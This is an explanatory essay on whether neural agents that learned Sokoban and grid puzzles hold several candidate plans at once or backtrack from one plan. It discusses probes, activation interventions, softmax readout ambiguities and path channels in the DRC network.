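# Parallel candidate plans as an alternative to backtracking in neural agents

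## Search, plans and how a network's plan is read out

In AI, planning means working out a sequence of future actions before carrying any of them out. Classical planning programs search for a plan by building possible sequences, checking where each one leads and keeping a good one. A programmer wrote the search, so anyone who reads the code can tell whether the program holds one sequence at a time or many. With a neural network, nobody can be sure of this in the same way. Some networks that learned a puzzle game through reinforcement learning, purely from reward, carry information about moves they will make dozens of steps later, and researchers can follow how that information changes before the network acts. On some puzzles, it indicates first one route and then another. The network may have dropped its first plan and built a second, which computer scientists call backtracking, or it may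 have held both plans from early on, with only their relative strength changing.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. It defines search as a process that generates several possible plans, whole or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. So a network could have a plan without searching. A *candidate plan* is a sequence of future moves that a network represents but may never carry out. Search needs more than one candidate plan, though not necessarily at the same time.

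### Sokoban, mazes and two ways to search

Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The board is a grid of floor squares and walls, with as many targets as boxes. The player moves one square up, down, left or right. Walking into a box pushes it one square further, unless a wall or another box blocks it. The player cannot pull boxes, and wins once every box is on a target.

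The ban on pulling makes mistakes permanent. To free a box from a corner, the player would have to stand inside one of the walls. A box against a long straight wall can slide along it but never leave it, so if no target lies on that line, the puzzle is lost, though the player may not notice for perhaps fifty moves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) notes that the game is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. A mistake in a plan does much less harm than a mistake on the board, as long as the network corrects it before pushing the box. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a level on which a network pushed itself into an unsolvable position when it had to move at once, but solved the level when it had more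 time to compute first.

Mazes are simpler, because the player can always walk back. A maze is a graph: each square is a node, and an edge joins two neighbouring squares with no wall between them. At a fork there is more than one way onward, and at a dead end there is none. Here is a maze with a single fork F, a start S and a goal G:

```
         A1 -- A2          (dead end)
        /
S -- F
        \
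         B1 -- B2 -- G     (goal)
```

Depth-first search and breadth-first search are two standard algorithms for finding a path on a grid. Both keep a list of paths, and at each step they take the first path off the list, extend it by one square in every possible direction, and put the extended paths back. The only difference is that depth-first search puts them at the front of the list, while breadth-first search puts them at the back.

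| After step | Depth-first search, paths in memory | Breadth-first search, paths in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | S |
| 1 | S-F | S-F |
| 2 | S-F-A1, S-F-B1 | S-F-A1, S-F-B1 |
| 3 | S-F-A1-A2, S-F-B1 | S-F-B1, S-F-A1-A2 |
| 4 | S-F-B1 | S-F-A1-A2, S-F-B1-B2 |
| 5 | S-F-B1-B2 | S-F-B1-B2 |
| 6 | S-F-B1-B2-G | S-F-B1-B2-G |

Depth-first search follows route A until step 4, when it finds no way on from A2. It then drops the path and backtracks to the alternative it left at the fork. *Uninformed Search Strategies*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines backtracking as exhausting the first choice at a node before going back for the next one. Breadth-first search never goes back. When route A reaches its dead end, route B is already two squares past the fork, and the search keeps extending it.

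While depth-first search explores route A, it keeps the stub of route B, S-F-B1, in memory. A stricter version of backtracking stores only a mark at the fork to show which branch it has tried. So a trace of the alternative doesn't prove that two plans were developing in parallel. One also has to check how far the alternative had developed.

The two methods also need different amounts of memory. Suppose every node has b ways onward. According to the textbook, depth-first search on a path of k steps stores at most k(b − 1) other paths, while breadth-first search stores at least b^(n−1) once it reaches paths of n steps. With two ways onward and ten steps, that is ten paths against 512. These figures assume that the program stores each path separately. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* also notes that an n × n grid can have exponentially many paths but has only n²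 nodes. A network that marks squares instead of listing paths can therefore represent many routes with little extra memory, so the figures aren't a strong reason to expect a small network to hold one plan at a time. If the network also updates all squares at once, both branches of the small maze grow in the same round, and G enters memory in round four instead of at step six.

Depth-first and breadth-first search are easy to tell apart when the search leaves a written record. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026), a paper on rearranging a network's layers as it runs, trained a network on search traces for loop-free 8 × 8 mazes. One depth-first trace runs along the top row from column 1 to column 4 and then back through columns 3 and 2. A breadth-first trace moves between branches, listing squares in order of distance from the start. The networks most relevant to this question leave no written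 record of their search.

### Recurrent networks and ticks

A neural network is a large arithmetic function. Training sets its weights, and the numbers it computes between input and output are its activations. An ordinary feedforward network computes its activations in a single pass. A recurrent network keeps some of them, its *hidden state*, and feeds them back into the next round of computation.

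Usually one round goes with one new piece of input, such as the next word or the next video frame. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, separated the two. Their Sokoban network runs the same recurrent function several times for each move in the game, and each of these rounds is a *tick*. With three ticks per move, the hidden state develops as

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

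where i_t is the encoded picture of the board, s_{t−1} is the state left over from the previous move, and f is the same function with the same weights each time. Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Thought Machines*, use ticks in the same sense for networks that process a single still image or maze, where the data contain no sequence at all.

The board stays the same between ticks of a single move, so any change in the hidden state during that time comes from the network's own computation. Researchers can extend this period with "thinking steps", in which they show the network the same board repeatedly and ignore the moves it outputs. In a 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. Without thinking steps, the network often walked in small circles instead, and 82% of these circles disappeared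 when it got the equivalent computation in advance. The network therefore does something useful during the ticks, but these results don't identify what it computes.

### Reading a plan from activations

A *readout* is any method that turns a network's activations into a statement about its current plan. The most common is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train on the activations while leaving the network itself alone. For a linear probe, the score of each possible answer k is a weighted sum of the activations h,

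score_k = w_k · h + b_k

and the probe reports the answer with the highest score. To build one for plans, researchers let the network play thousands of levels, record the hidden state at each move, and label each square with what later happened there: a box left it upwards, say, or no box ever left it. Once they have fitted the weights, they can apply the probe to a hidden state from the middle of a level, tick by tick if they like, and draw the result on the board as arrows.

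Probes are deliberately simple. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey by Yonatan Belinkov, relays the worry that a more complex probe might infer features that the network never uses. Probing for plans has a further limitation, because the labels record only what the agent eventually did and the probe reports one direction per square. If "right" scores slightly higher than "down" on the square at a fork, the drawing shows only an arrow to the right, and the reader has to inspect the scores to find the alternative.

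Sometimes a probe is unnecessary. In many networks for grid puzzles, the hidden state is a stack of grids called *channels*, each with one number per board square. If a channel's values are high exactly where a box will later move right, researchers can read that part of the plan directly from the channel. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this for a Sokoban network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. This method removes the worry that the probe computed the plan itself. It also preserves how strongly the network represents each route, so a weak route remains visible next to a strong one.

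### Why interventions show more

Either kind of readout shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting networks, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing, which a probe can detect even though no later computation uses it. Testing whether the network uses the information requires an *intervention*, in which researchers change the activations or weights during a run and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

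Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probing and activation patching on a vision network that counts objects. The network divides an image into patches and keeps a set of activations for each. They ran it on an image with two objects and on the same image with one object removed, then copied the activations of a single patch from one run into the other. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from an object's patch with over 90% accuracy, but copying that patch had no effect. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but copying the patch of an object that appeared in *both* images changed the answer from one to two. The probe therefore found the count where the network no longer used it and largely missed it where the network did.

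Part of the trouble lies in how people fit probes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that for a regression probe, the weight on each independent direction of activity is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is that direction's covariance with the quantity of interest, σ² its variance, n the number of examples and λ a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction that hardly varies gets an enormous weight from a tiny, possibly accidental covariance. In the language model Llama-2-7B, their unpenalized probe for people's birth years had the smallest reading error, but editing the activations along its direction had no more effect than doing nothing. A penalized probe read the years less accurately and steered the model far better. One might put this down to overfitting, since they scored the probes on the same data they fitted them to. But the same thing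 happened in a toy network for which the data covered every possible input up to the chosen length, so overfitting cannot be the whole story.

In the 2024 Sokoban paper by Taufeeque and colleagues, a probe predicted the agent's direction of movement fairly well (an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, of 72 out of 100), but edits based on it changed the agent's move as intended only 7% of the time. These failures are hard to interpret because the edits changed the activations for one square at a time, which left contradictory information about the route on all the others, and strong edits could make the agent behave at random. I think a successful intervention is good evidence that the network uses a representation, while a failed one is rather weak evidence that it doesn't.

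### When the readout changes its answer

In one example from Bush and colleagues, the arrows from their probe first trace a short route for a box and later a longer one. Their caption describes an agent that evaluates the tempting route, concludes that it is infeasible and forms an alternative. That may well be right, and their interventions do show that the plan in the network influences its moves. But the arrows show only when each route became visible to the probe, so the network may have been building the longer route all along.

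A readout can also track something related to the plan rather than the plan itself. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) studied language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Just before one model first mentioned a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 97% of the time. A second probe, fitted to the final answer at the same positions, was right 22% of the time, close to chance. Someone looking only for "the answer" could easily mistake a passing mention for a decision and the next mention for a changed decision. But in another model on a different task, the final answer was easier to read than the candidate about to be mentioned.

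If the hidden state contains both routes at once, the network holds a *superposition of plans*, meaning several candidate plans in one hidden state. The term is unrelated to "superposition" in interpretability research, where a network represents many features with few neurons. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for simultaneous plans in 2024. They saw the plan for one box change during a level but found no evidence of two plans at once or of a mechanism for comparing them. They reported low confidence in their conclusion that the network does not search.

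In the small maze, a readout that gives a single answer barely distinguishes depth-first from breadth-first search. Suppose it reports only which branch the longest path in memory has taken, with ties going to A. For depth-first search, it reports A after steps 2 and 3, and B from step 4 on. For breadth-first search, it reports A after steps 2, 3 and 4, and B from step 5 on. The two records differ only by a one-step delay, although only depth-first search went back to the fork.

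## Three explanations of a change of plan

If a readout shows route A for several ticks and then route B, at least three processes could have produced that record. Under *reweighting*, the network holds both A and B before the change, and only their relative strength changes. Under *commit-and-undo*, it holds only A, removes some or all of it, and then builds B. Under *single-plan editing*, it holds one route throughout and repairs it locally until it has become B, without keeping other candidates or returning to an earlier choice. Versions of all three have defenders in older AI, neuroscience or recent work on neural networks, although few of them use these names.

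### Reweighting

In the strongest form of reweighting, the network already represents the whole of route B while A leads, and it keeps estimating how good B is. The plan changes when B overtakes A in strength, and the network doesn't need to build anything at that moment.

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a classical AI program that worked much like this. Problem solvers of the 1980s often relied on a truth maintenance system (TMS), a component that records which facts the program currently treats as true and what each one depends on. De Kleer's version labels every derived fact with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Suppose assumption P implies q, assumption R implies s, and q and s then turn out to be incompatible. A conventional system must give up P or R, but de Kleer's keeps both {P, q} and {R, s} and drops only the conclusions that needed P and R together.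 To move from one set to the other, it checks which facts hold under the new assumptions, so it retracts nothing and rarely backtracks. One use was finding faults in electronic circuits, where the program chooses its next measurement by comparing incompatible predictions and so needs all of them in memory. The system does not grade assumption sets by strength, since each set is either possible or ruled out.

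The graded version comes from neuroscience. According to the affordance competition hypothesis, the brain prepares several movements at the same time, and they compete until one has enough support. *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* (Zhong, Pouratian and Christopoulos, 2025) applies this hypothesis to changes of mind. On this account, the neurons that took part in the original choice stay active, and the same competition carries out the switch.

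*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) makes the boldest claim about artificial networks. It studies a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, that feeds its own hidden vector back in as input instead of writing words. The network must decide which of two nodes can be reached from a given start in a directed graph. The paper proves that two layers are enough if the network takes D steps, where D is the longest distance between two nodes, because a single vector can encode several search frontiers at once. A network that has to write down one node at a time must pick a branch, so it searches either greedily or depth-first with backtracking. For such networks with a fixed number of layers, the best known result needs on the order of n² steps in a graph of n nodes. The proof shows that such a superposition is possible and useful, but not that a given network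 has one. A frontier is also less than a set of complete candidate plans, since it contains only the places the search has reached.

### Commit-and-undo

The conventional TMS that de Kleer wanted to replace is a good model of the opposite view. It marks every fact as "in" or "out", and the facts that are in must never contradict each other, so the program works in one context at a time. When a contradiction appears, the program looks up which assumptions caused it and withdraws one of them. In the terms of the small maze, lecture notes from Cardiff University describe the conventional system as searching depth-first and backtracking, and de Kleer's as searching breadth-first, with the added work of maintaining many contexts.

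A commit-and-undo account must also specify how far back the network goes. De Kleer illustrates this with a toy problem in which x, y and z can each be 0 or 1 and each feeds a demanding calculation. Trying all eight combinations from scratch takes 24 of these calculations. Chronological backtracking, which always reopens the most recent choice, takes 14, of which eight are still avoidable. Part of the waste comes from changing z after a contradiction that involved only x and y. *Dependency-directed* backtracking skips z and reopens a choice that contributed to the failure. In a neural network, the strongest form of commit-and-undo therefore requires a signal that the current route has failed, some record of the choice to reopen, and no trace of B as a route until A is gone.

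The corresponding theory of human movement, "go-stop-go", holds that a separate pause mechanism inhibits the current movement before the brain generates a new one. According to Zhong and colleagues, its supporters point to the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that seems to help cancel movements already selected or under way.

### Single-plan editing

When a plan stops working, a planner can make a new one or repair the old one, and researchers have long compared the two approaches. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues used "stability" to mean the similarity between the old plan and its replacement. According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), they found that repair could produce new plans faster than planning from scratch, and with fewer revisions. Those programs repaired plans that failed during execution. A recurrent network could do something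 similar before acting, by changing a small part of its hidden state at each tick.

Rodrigues and Kang come close to this view in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026). They concluded that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small recurrent network that solves grid puzzles, refines a single solution state under the puzzle's constraints. On Sudoku, the average number of wrong cells falls steadily over sixteen rounds, though the network could still make abrupt reversals on individual puzzles. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), Ren and Liu also describe HRM as working on a single candidate, but repairing it less. In their account, the network settles into the first fixed point it reaches (a state that further rounds leave unchanged), whether or not that state is a correct solution.

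Editing and commit-and-undo differ in what happens to the part of the plan after the change. Suppose a route has ten moves and the fourth is blocked. A program that backtracks to the fourth move discards everything that followed from it, while one that edits the plan can insert a detour and keep the last six moves.

*HRM-Agent* (2025) compares two versions of an agent in a four-room world whose doors open and close. One version carries its hidden state over from the previous move, and the other resets it. If the first version uses its existing plan, its state should start closer to where it ends up and get there sooner. Such a small change would count against a full rebuild, but it would not establish editing, because the state might also change little in a network that held both the old and new routes and only shifted their strengths.

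### Wording that leaves the choice open

The best-known descriptions of the Sokoban networks don't make clear which explanation the researchers favour. Bush and colleagues say that their agent's algorithm strongly resembles "parallelized bidirectional search". *Bidirectional* means that routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The meaning of *parallelized* is less clear, because they write in the text that the agent extends multiple plans simultaneously, but in the matching caption that it extends many parts of its plan in parallel. A Sokoban level has several boxes whose routes can all belong to one solution, so an agent can grow routes in parallel without holding a leading plan and a rival for the same box. The same caption describes an infeasible route that gives way to an alternative, which sounds like commit-and-undo, while a plan that the agent "adapts" by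 sending a box to a different target sounds more like editing.

In their 2025 paper on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues describe negative values that spread back from an obstacle, prune the last few steps of a route and let an alternative plan emerge. They call this "a form of backtracking". The alternative could emerge because the network only then builds it, or because it already existed and no longer has a stronger competitor. In their conclusion, they use "backtrack" to mean lowering the activations in path channels, which fits either explanation.

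All three explanations appear in one section of *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), the paper that introduced HRM. The paper decodes the model's provisional answer after each round and draws it. In mazes, the model seemed to explore several paths at once and then eliminate the bad ones. In Sudoku, it seemed to search depth-first and backtrack from dead ends. On ARC, a set of puzzles about transforming coloured grids, it made incremental adjustments. The paper says that a definitive answer is beyond its scope. These differences may be real, but the drawing method could have produced some of them. A decoded answer contains one symbol per cell. Two rival paths through a maze mostly occupy different cells, so both can appear in the picture, but two rival digits for the same Sudoku cell cannot. If the model represented both digits at once and shifted its preference from one to the other, the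 picture would look like backtracking.

### One readout, three processes

The same problem arises with numbers. Let a and b be the strengths with which a network represents routes A and B. Many readouts pass such strengths through a *softmax*, which turns them into positive shares that add up to one:

share of B = e^b / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b))

Suppose A starts at 2.0 and loses 0.5 per tick, while B stays at 1.0. At tick 0, a − b is 1, so B's share is 1/(1 + 2.718), or 0.27. It rises to 0.38, 0.50, 0.62 and 0.73 over the next four ticks. The readout gives A for two ticks, a tie, and then B for two ticks, although B's value has not changed.

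A commit-and-undo process can produce exactly the same shares. Here, strength means the fraction of a route that the network holds. The network starts with all of A and none of B, erases A one half at a time, and then builds B one half at a time. An editing process can also produce these shares, for example if each route has four squares of its own and the network swaps one of A's squares for one of B's at every tick.

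| Tick | B's share | Reweighting: a, b | Commit-and-undo: a, b | Single-plan editing: a, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 2.0, 1.0 | 1.0, 0 | 1.0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 1.5, 1.0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.75, 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.5, 1.0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0, 1.0 | 0, 1.0 | 0, 1.0 |

The shares agree because they depend only on a − b, which runs 1.0, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1.0 in all three cases. The processes differ in the strengths of A and B. Under reweighting, B is at 1.0 from the start and the total falls from 3.0 to 1.0. Under commit-and-undo, B is at zero until tick 3, and the total falls to zero and then recovers. Under editing, the total stays constant. The 50:50 tie at tick 2 comes from two complete routes under reweighting, an empty state under commit-and-undo, and a hybrid of two half-routes under editing.

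A readout whose shares must add up to one therefore cannot distinguish a gain in B's strength from a loss in A's. If A had stayed at 2.0 while B climbed from 1.0 to 3.0, the shares would again have been the same. A positive share also doesn't show that the network represents B. A strength of zero contributes e^0 = 1 to the sum, so in the commit-and-undo column B has a share of 0.27 at tick 0, when the network holds no part of B. A softmax share is zero only if the strength is minus infinity.

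Biologists who count microbes know this problem well, because DNA sequencing gives them proportions, not amounts. In *Establishing microbial composition measurement standards with reference frames*, Morton, Marotz and colleagues (2019) imagine two equally common species, one of which is twice as common as the other after a treatment. That species may have quadrupled while the other doubled, stayed constant while the other halved, or halved while the other fell to a quarter. The paper also reports a real case in which proportions were misleading. In saliva samples taken before and after toothbrushing, the proportion of *Actinomyces* bacteria rose significantly, but cell counts showed that the total number of bacteria had dropped and that *Actinomyces* had declined, though less than *Haemophilus*.

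If researchers fitted a probe through a softmax, its raw scores still measure each route only relative to the others. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities the same, so the training data cannot determine the overall level of the scores. The usual squared penalty on large weights selects the solution in which the weight vectors of all classes sum to zero. The scores then have a constant sum, so when route A's score falls, the total of the other scores must rise, even if the network's representation of route B stays the same. Researchers can avoid this constraint by using a separate yes-or-no probe for each route or by reading path channels directly.

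The probes in Bush and colleagues' study allow only one direction per square, so they can never show both routes at a fork. They could still show arrows further along both routes, so an isolated piece of route on the far side of the board may be a better sign of a rival plan than anything at the fork. In language models, *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) counts a reversal as backtracking when one answer has the highest softmax probability for at least three rounds and another later does the same and wins. Reweighting would also meet this criterion.

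Shares can still be useful. In the model of reaching movements that Zhong and colleagues use, the brain computes a normalized "relative desirability" for each movement and weights its commands by that value. If a network acts on relative strength, a softmax readout may predict its next move very well, but it won't show how the relative strength changed.

### Where the explanations part

While the rival plan, B, is losing, the network could keep its whole route, only its first move, or nothing. In the small maze, depth-first search kept a stub of the rival, while breadth-first search kept a route nearly as long as the leader. When a conventional TMS withdraws an assumption, it marks the conclusions as out but doesn't delete them, and if the assumption returns, it reinstates them without repeating the work. A neural network could likewise hold a dormant trace of B that has no influence on the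 current plan but makes B quick to restore. The difference should be clearest when B takes over. If the network kept the whole route, B is complete at that tick, but if it kept only the first move, it still has to build the rest.

In the example, the leading plan, A, loses 0.5 per tick. B may be inhibiting A by half of B's own strength (0.5 × 1.0), or A may run into a wall, sending a failure signal back along A that removes 0.5 at every tick. Both explanations give the same numbers, but they predict different results if B is deleted at tick 0. A would stay at 2.0 if inhibition caused the loss, and would keep falling if the failure signal did.

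Inhibition has a further difficulty as an explanation of reversals. Suppose the two routes inhibit each other equally, each losing w times the other's strength per tick:

a′ = a − w·b  and  b′ = b − w·a, so that a′ − b′ = (1 + w)(a − b)

The gap between the leading route and its rival, B, grows at every tick, so the leader stays ahead. This is how a winner-takes-all mechanism is supposed to settle a contest. B can overtake only if something else intervenes, such as a failure signal, new support for B, or inhibition that is stronger in one direction than in the other. Evidence that rival routes inhibit each other therefore shows that the network holds several candidates, but it doesn't yet explain why an established leader would lose.

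*Does the network update the rival's worth while the rival is losing?* B's constant 1.0 could come from repeated evaluation that gives the same result each time, or it could be an estimate that hasn't been updated since tick 0. Only a change that affects B alone would distinguish these cases. If a door on route B closes while A is still ahead, a network that keeps evaluating both routes should lower b immediately. A network with a stale estimate would switch to B later and only then detect the closed door.

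*Which parts of the old route survive the change?* This question is needed to identify single-plan editing, because there is no rival plan to look for. But in Sokoban, editing is hardest to recognize by this test, because a network that plans from both ends can prune the half of a route that starts at the box and keep the half that starts at the target. The later moves then survive, as they would under editing, even though the network backtracked to a choice near the box.

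### Mixed answers

These questions are independent, so a network can match reweighting on one and commit-and-undo on another. Recursive best-first search, a standard algorithm that Korf introduced in *Linear-Space Best-First Search*, already combines the two in this way. It always works on the route with the lowest estimated total cost. To save memory, according to course notes from MIT's *6.034 Artificial Intelligence* (2004), it stores the cost of the second-best route and explores the best route until that route's cost exceeds the stored figure. It then discards what it has explored, records the new cost and switches to the second-best route.

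Suppose route A has an estimated cost of 4 and route B has 6. The program explores A until every continuation costs at least 7. It then deletes everything beyond A's first node, records a 7 there, and starts on B. If B later rises to 8, the program returns to A and has to rebuild the route. As in the reweighting example, A's estimate rose above B's, which had not changed. Yet the program never developed both routes at once. It deleted its work on A before building B, and while it explored A, it stored only B's starting point and estimated cost. Finding a constant value for B inside a network therefore does not show that the network also contains route B.

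People may also use both methods. Zhong and colleagues had volunteers move a joystick towards a target that sometimes disappeared, forcing them to switch to another. In some trials the other target had been visible from the start, and in the rest it appeared only at the switch. Volunteers started moving later when they expected that they might have to stop, but not when they expected to switch. This is evidence against a pause mechanism that the brain prepares for every kind of change. Once they were moving, volunteers switched more slowly if they had known the alternative beforehand. The difference remained when six more volunteers did the task without rewards, so lower rewards don't explain it. Zhong and colleagues infer that known alternatives compete directly, while switching to an unknown one requires a pause first. Mutual inhibition could explain why a prepared alternative is slower,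 because the losing movement may have to recover from suppression. The evidence for the mechanism is indirect, since it comes from interpreting reaction times through a model.

When an agent writes its plans down, we can read the order of events. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a model for Sokoban that first learned two formats from examples: writing one plan, or writing two and choosing between them. Reinforcement learning then merged the formats. In nearly all later comparisons, the model wrote one plan, predicted its outcome, and added a second only after judging the first unsuccessful. As under commit-and-undo, the second plan did not exist while the first was still favored, but the rejected plan remained in the text, complete and available for comparison. Writing forces plans into a sequence, a restriction that does not apply to a hidden state. For the Sokoban network with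 path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues report both inhibition between rival directions and negative values spreading back from obstacles, so no single mechanism fully explains why a leading plan is dropped.

### When the dispute is only about words

Suppose two researchers agree on the strength of both routes at every square and every tick, and on what would happen if either route were deleted. One calls the weakening of A "backtracking" because a failure signal travelled back along it. The other objects that B was present the whole time. They disagree only about whether "backtracking" requires considering one plan at a time. In the strict sense it does, so if B was complete before A weakened, the process is reweighting, regardless of what weakened A.

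The same can happen with faint traces. If B has a strength of 0.05 while A leads, no threshold can settle whether the network holds B. If deleting the trace makes B appear later or in a worse form, the network was relying on it, and the question has a factual answer. If deleting it changes nothing, whether to call B present or absent is a matter of choice.

The dispute is about more than words, even though the final solutions agree. De Kleer points out that the search strategies he compares ultimately find the same solutions, and his whole argument is about the work they do to find them. In the numerical example, all three networks end with the same plan at the same strength. But if the agent had to move at tick 2, the reweighting network would have two complete routes to choose from, the editing network would have half of each route, and the commit-and-undo network would have no plan.

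## Two routes at once in a Sokoban-playing network

Some of the most direct evidence that a neural network can hold rival plans comes from a single Sokoban level where one box can reach its target by two equally good routes. Both routes appear in the network's activations before its first move, and one fades within a few ticks. When researchers cut the connections through which the routes inhibit each other, both remain. Earlier work had described parallel planning in this kind of network, but most of its examples are routes for different boxes. The network doesn't have to choose between those routes because a solution needs all of them.

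### The DRC network

Guez, Mirza and colleagues called their design the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent layer with *gates*, numbers that control what enters its memory and what leaves it. At each tick, a layer computes

c_new = f · c_old + i · j  and  h = o · tanh(c_new)

where c is the layer's memory and h its output. The layer works out f, i, j and o afresh at every tick from the board, the output of the layer before it and its own previous output. Since j lies between 0 and 1, a value near 0 keeps new information out. Since i and o lie between −1 and 1, h can be negative, and the network uses negative values to mark squares where a route must not go.

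"Conv" stands for convolutional. The memory is a stack of grids, and the layer computes each square's new value from the 3 × 3 window around it, using the same set of weights, called a *kernel*, everywhere on the board. A route can therefore grow in many places at once, but only by one square each time a layer runs.

DRC(3,3) has three of these layers and runs all three at each of three ticks per move. The third layer's output feeds into the first layer at the next tick, so the network performs nine layer computations in sequence before each move. A feedforward part then turns the third layer's final output into a move. The network has 32 channels per layer, 96 in total, and about 1.29 million weights. The training reward is 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box the network puts on a target, minus 0.1 for each move.

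The evidence comes from two separately trained networks. Bush and colleagues trained one for 250 million moves. Taufeeque and colleagues trained the other for two billion moves in 2024 and later examined it channel by channel.

### What the probes could and couldn't establish

Bush and colleagues fitted probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Each probe has five possible outputs: up, down, left, right and never.

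The smaller probes read the 32 activations of one layer at one square, which takes 5 × 32 = 160 weights. The larger ones read a 3 × 3 window and use 1,440 weights. Both did far better than comparison probes that read only the board, and the larger window hardly helped. The network therefore stores its plan for a square at that square, so it is reasonable to draw the plan as arrows on the board.

To see how plans develop, Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps (15 extra ticks) before its first move on 1,000 levels. Over those ticks, the probes' predictions in all three layers increasingly matched the moves the agent later made, as one would expect if the network plans gradually. But the match would improve whether a rival route faded, the network undid a dead end, or it repaired a single route, so the improvement doesn't show how many plans there were.

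The interventions used levels with exactly two routes to the same result, one short and one long. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. Bush and colleagues added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels for the agent's own path and 200 for a box's path, and compared the probe's vectors with random ones of similar size.

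| Layer | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates for random vectors varied widely between sets, but the gap is large in most rows. The agent clearly acts on what the probes read. It's less clear whether the network already held a weak version of the long route or built it after the intervention, which blocked the short route and supplied the first step of the long one. The agent would take the long route in either case.

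### Parallel growth without rivals

Bush and colleagues give five examples of what they call parallel planning. In four of them, the routes that grow during the same tick lead to two different targets. The caption of the fifth refers only to two parts of the plan. A convolutional network updates all squares at once, so routes for different boxes will grow together even if the network never evaluates an alternative route for any box.

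A few of the paper's other examples come closer to rivalry. On one level, the arrows lead two boxes to the same target for the first three ticks. One of these boxes can't reach any other target, and over the next two ticks the other box gets a new route elsewhere. The two routes compete for one target, and the probe can show both because they start on different squares. Still, the network may have planned for each box separately until the routes conflicted. That would be a conflict within one plan, and the rerouted box had only one visible route at a time.

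The most suggestive case is a box in the lower left of a level. The network first extends a route from this box towards the targets in the lower right. Later it connects the box to a route leading to the top-left target, which the caption says the agent has already constructed. If most of that route existed before the switch, the box had two possible destinations for a while, and only the connection at the box changed. Reweighting would look much like this through a probe that draws one arrow per square. But this is only one example, and Bush and colleagues didn't measure how complete the second route was before the switch.

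The network may also stop looking for alternatives. In five examples, Bush and colleagues removed a wall after the agent had started to plan, which opened a shorter route for a box. The plan switched to the new route in three examples and stayed the same in the other two. The researchers conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and doesn't search further. If so, competing routes may exist mainly in the first few moves, before the network has finished any route.

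In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026), Du and Chung gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban player and asked whether it forms internal plans. They did not show the teams the earlier paper, which Chung co-wrote, and checked the teams' reports against 11 of its findings, including that the network can extend several partial plans in parallel.

Du and Chung give no separate result for the item on parallel plans. They report that the teams recovered an average of 63.9% of the four findings about how plans form, and that they failed to recover the one about planning from both ends. The four scores therefore add up to 255.6. If planning from both ends scored 0 and two other items scored the maximum of 100 each, parallel plans scored at least 55.6, so the reports probably met this criterion more often than not. But routes for two different boxes would also meet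 it, so the result supports parallel growth but doesn't show whether the plans were competing alternatives. Du and Chung also say they can't rule out that the AI models saw the original paper in training.

### Path channels and the kernels that extend them

The stronger evidence comes from reading the channels directly. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of their network by hand and classed 59 as path channels. Twenty of these mark box moves in one direction, ten mark agent moves, and the rest combine several directions.

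To test the classification, they erased what a channel had stored from the previous move, so that it could hold only what the network recomputed from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. The reduction was 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels. They also edited the box channels during play, and in 86.3% of cases they could get the agent to make at least one move it would not otherwise have made.

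Because each path channel has a known meaning, the weights between the channels become readable too. A route starts where the network sees a box or a target. One set of kernels responds to these objects and activates path channels on the squares next to them. Other kernels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call *plan extension kernels*, lengthen the route:

- If a box will move right from a square, it will next be on the square to the right. A forward kernel activates the "right" channel there.
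- For a box to move right from a square, it first has to get there, perhaps from the square to the left. A backward kernel activates the "right" channel on that square.
- Turn kernels do the same but pass the activation to another direction's channel, for example from "right" to "down".

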